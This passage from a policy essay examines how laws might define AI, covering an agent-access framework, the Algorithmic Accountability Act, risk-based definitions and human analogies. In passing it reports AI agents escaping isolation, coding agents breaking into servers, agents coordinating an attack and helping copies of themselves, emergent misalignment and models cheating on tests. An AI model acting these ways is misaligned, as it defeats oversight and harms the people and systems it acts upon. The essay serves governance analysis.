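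The framework focuses on what an agent can access. It says an organisation should limit each agent's tools, data and permissions, give it an identity so that its actions are traceable, and decide which actions need a person's approval. For the retailer's recruitment agent, access to applicants' social media accounts would need separate approval, whoever set the agent's goal. The guidance also recommends testing agents together as well as individually, introducing them gradually and monitoring them afterwards, so it deals more directly with groups of agents and later changes than the July FRONTIER Act.

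However, companies can ignore the framework without penalty, and the framework's advice mostly helps organisations that deploy agents in their own business. It would help less when an AI developer removes safeguards to test a new model's hacking skills. The framework also depends on controls that work, and OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents failed. It would work best alongside a law that required developers to report escapes.

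### Regulating decisions and risks instead of AI

Legislators can avoid some of these problems by not defining AI at all. Garcia argues that AI makes many dangers larger or harder to see but seldom creates entirely new ones. Discrimination, unsafe products and deceptive sales practices are older than computers, and a law can prohibit them without mentioning AI.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in 2019, partly takes this approach. It defines an "automated decision system" as a computational process that makes a decision, or helps a person make one, that affects consumers. The bill would require large companies to assess their high-risk systems for problems such as inaccuracy and bias. Its definition would cover both a trained model and the employer's points table, which probably falls outside the AI Act.

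The definition suits harms that come from decisions about people. It also fits the pricing program, because a price affects consumers. But a bias assessment would probably not reveal that competing programs had pushed up margins. The definition doesn't help with Evo 2, which makes no decisions about consumers, or with coding agents that break into a server.

Congress never passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act, but its wording influenced California's privacy rules and a proposed ban on state AI regulation in President Trump's 2025 budget bill. Congress removed the ban before passing the budget bill. A broad definition would have extended the Act's safeguards to more systems, but in the ban it would have prevented states from regulating a wider range of systems. Legislators who copy a definition should therefore check what effect it would have in the new law.

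Schuett would keep definitions but drop the general term "AI". He proposes that lawmakers identify the risks they want to reduce and then define the sources of those risks, which may be techniques, applications or capabilities. A rule on engineered viruses could cover models trained mainly on biological sequences and any other model that can design a working virus. A rule on agents could cover software that can act on other people's computers without approval. Neither rule would require anyone to decide whether the software was intelligent.

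This approach is the best for known dangers, because each rule can use the kind of definition that suits it. It is weaker against unexpected dangers. Before July 2026, few legislators would have written a rule about agents that use a shared message board to plan an attack. A general duty to report loss of control would help, since it would produce information about dangers that nobody had listed.

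Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley are more sceptical. In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), they argue that there may be no right definition of robots or AI, because even a careful one soon covers too much, covers too little or becomes irrelevant. They think California's bot law defines "bot" so broadly that it might include some people who use smartphones. US vehicle safety standards, by contrast, were too narrow, because they assumed a human driver and so fitted self-driving cars badly.

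They recommend regulating conduct rather than kinds of machine ("verbs, not nouns"). Where a law must single out robots, they would let courts decide case by case what counts as one, guided by functional criteria. If a fixed definition is unavoidable, they want it to be temporary and prefer that regulators, not legislators, write it.

The main objection to deciding case by case is that developers need to know in advance whether a law covers them. A company can't test a model before release, or report an incident within 15 days, if it must wait for a court to decide whether the duty applies. Uncertainty also favours large companies, which can afford legal advice. Deciding case by case might also make courts rely more on comparisons with humans, since a judge will probably find it easier to recognise a talking machine as a robot than a model that writes DNA.

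Casey and Lemley's advice works well for liability after harm occurs. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, doesn't depend on a definition of AI. Duties that apply before harm occurs need a clearer definition of what they cover. An imperfect definition that a regulator reviews every year, with power to raise or lower its thresholds, would serve developers better than none.

### When comparisons with people help

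Comparing AI systems to humans may also help predict what some of them will do. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then train many of them to behave like helpful assistants. The models may pick up human habits along with human language, even though they work very differently from a brain.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it gave users code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class.

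The code was equally flawed in both versions, so a description of the code alone would not explain the difference. A comparison with people easily explains it. Someone who secretly sabotages customers is likely to be untrustworthy in other ways, while a teacher who shows students a flaw is not. Still, finding a fitting analogy after an experiment is easier than correctly predicting the result beforehand.

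Vaid's experiments on cheating also fit the analogy. But a tester could not have used the analogy to predict how sharply one accepted cheat would raise GPT-4.1's cheating rate, or that Claude Opus 5.5 would never cheat. It is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size, and it is little help in predicting which model will change.

There is no similar reason to expect human habits from Evo 2, which learned from DNA, or from a pricing program that learned only from prices and profits. Even language models may become less humanlike as developers train them more on rewards for completing tasks. Some agents in the July attack acted to help copies of themselves, accepting that their own runs would probably fail. This behavior is hard to predict from what an ordinary employee would do.

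Comparisons with people are therefore more useful for choosing tests than for deciding which systems a law covers. A tester who knows that employees skip steps before a deadline can give a coding agent a deadline and see whether it skips its safety checks. But the tester has to run a thousand agents together to learn whether they would pass the shortcut on to one another.
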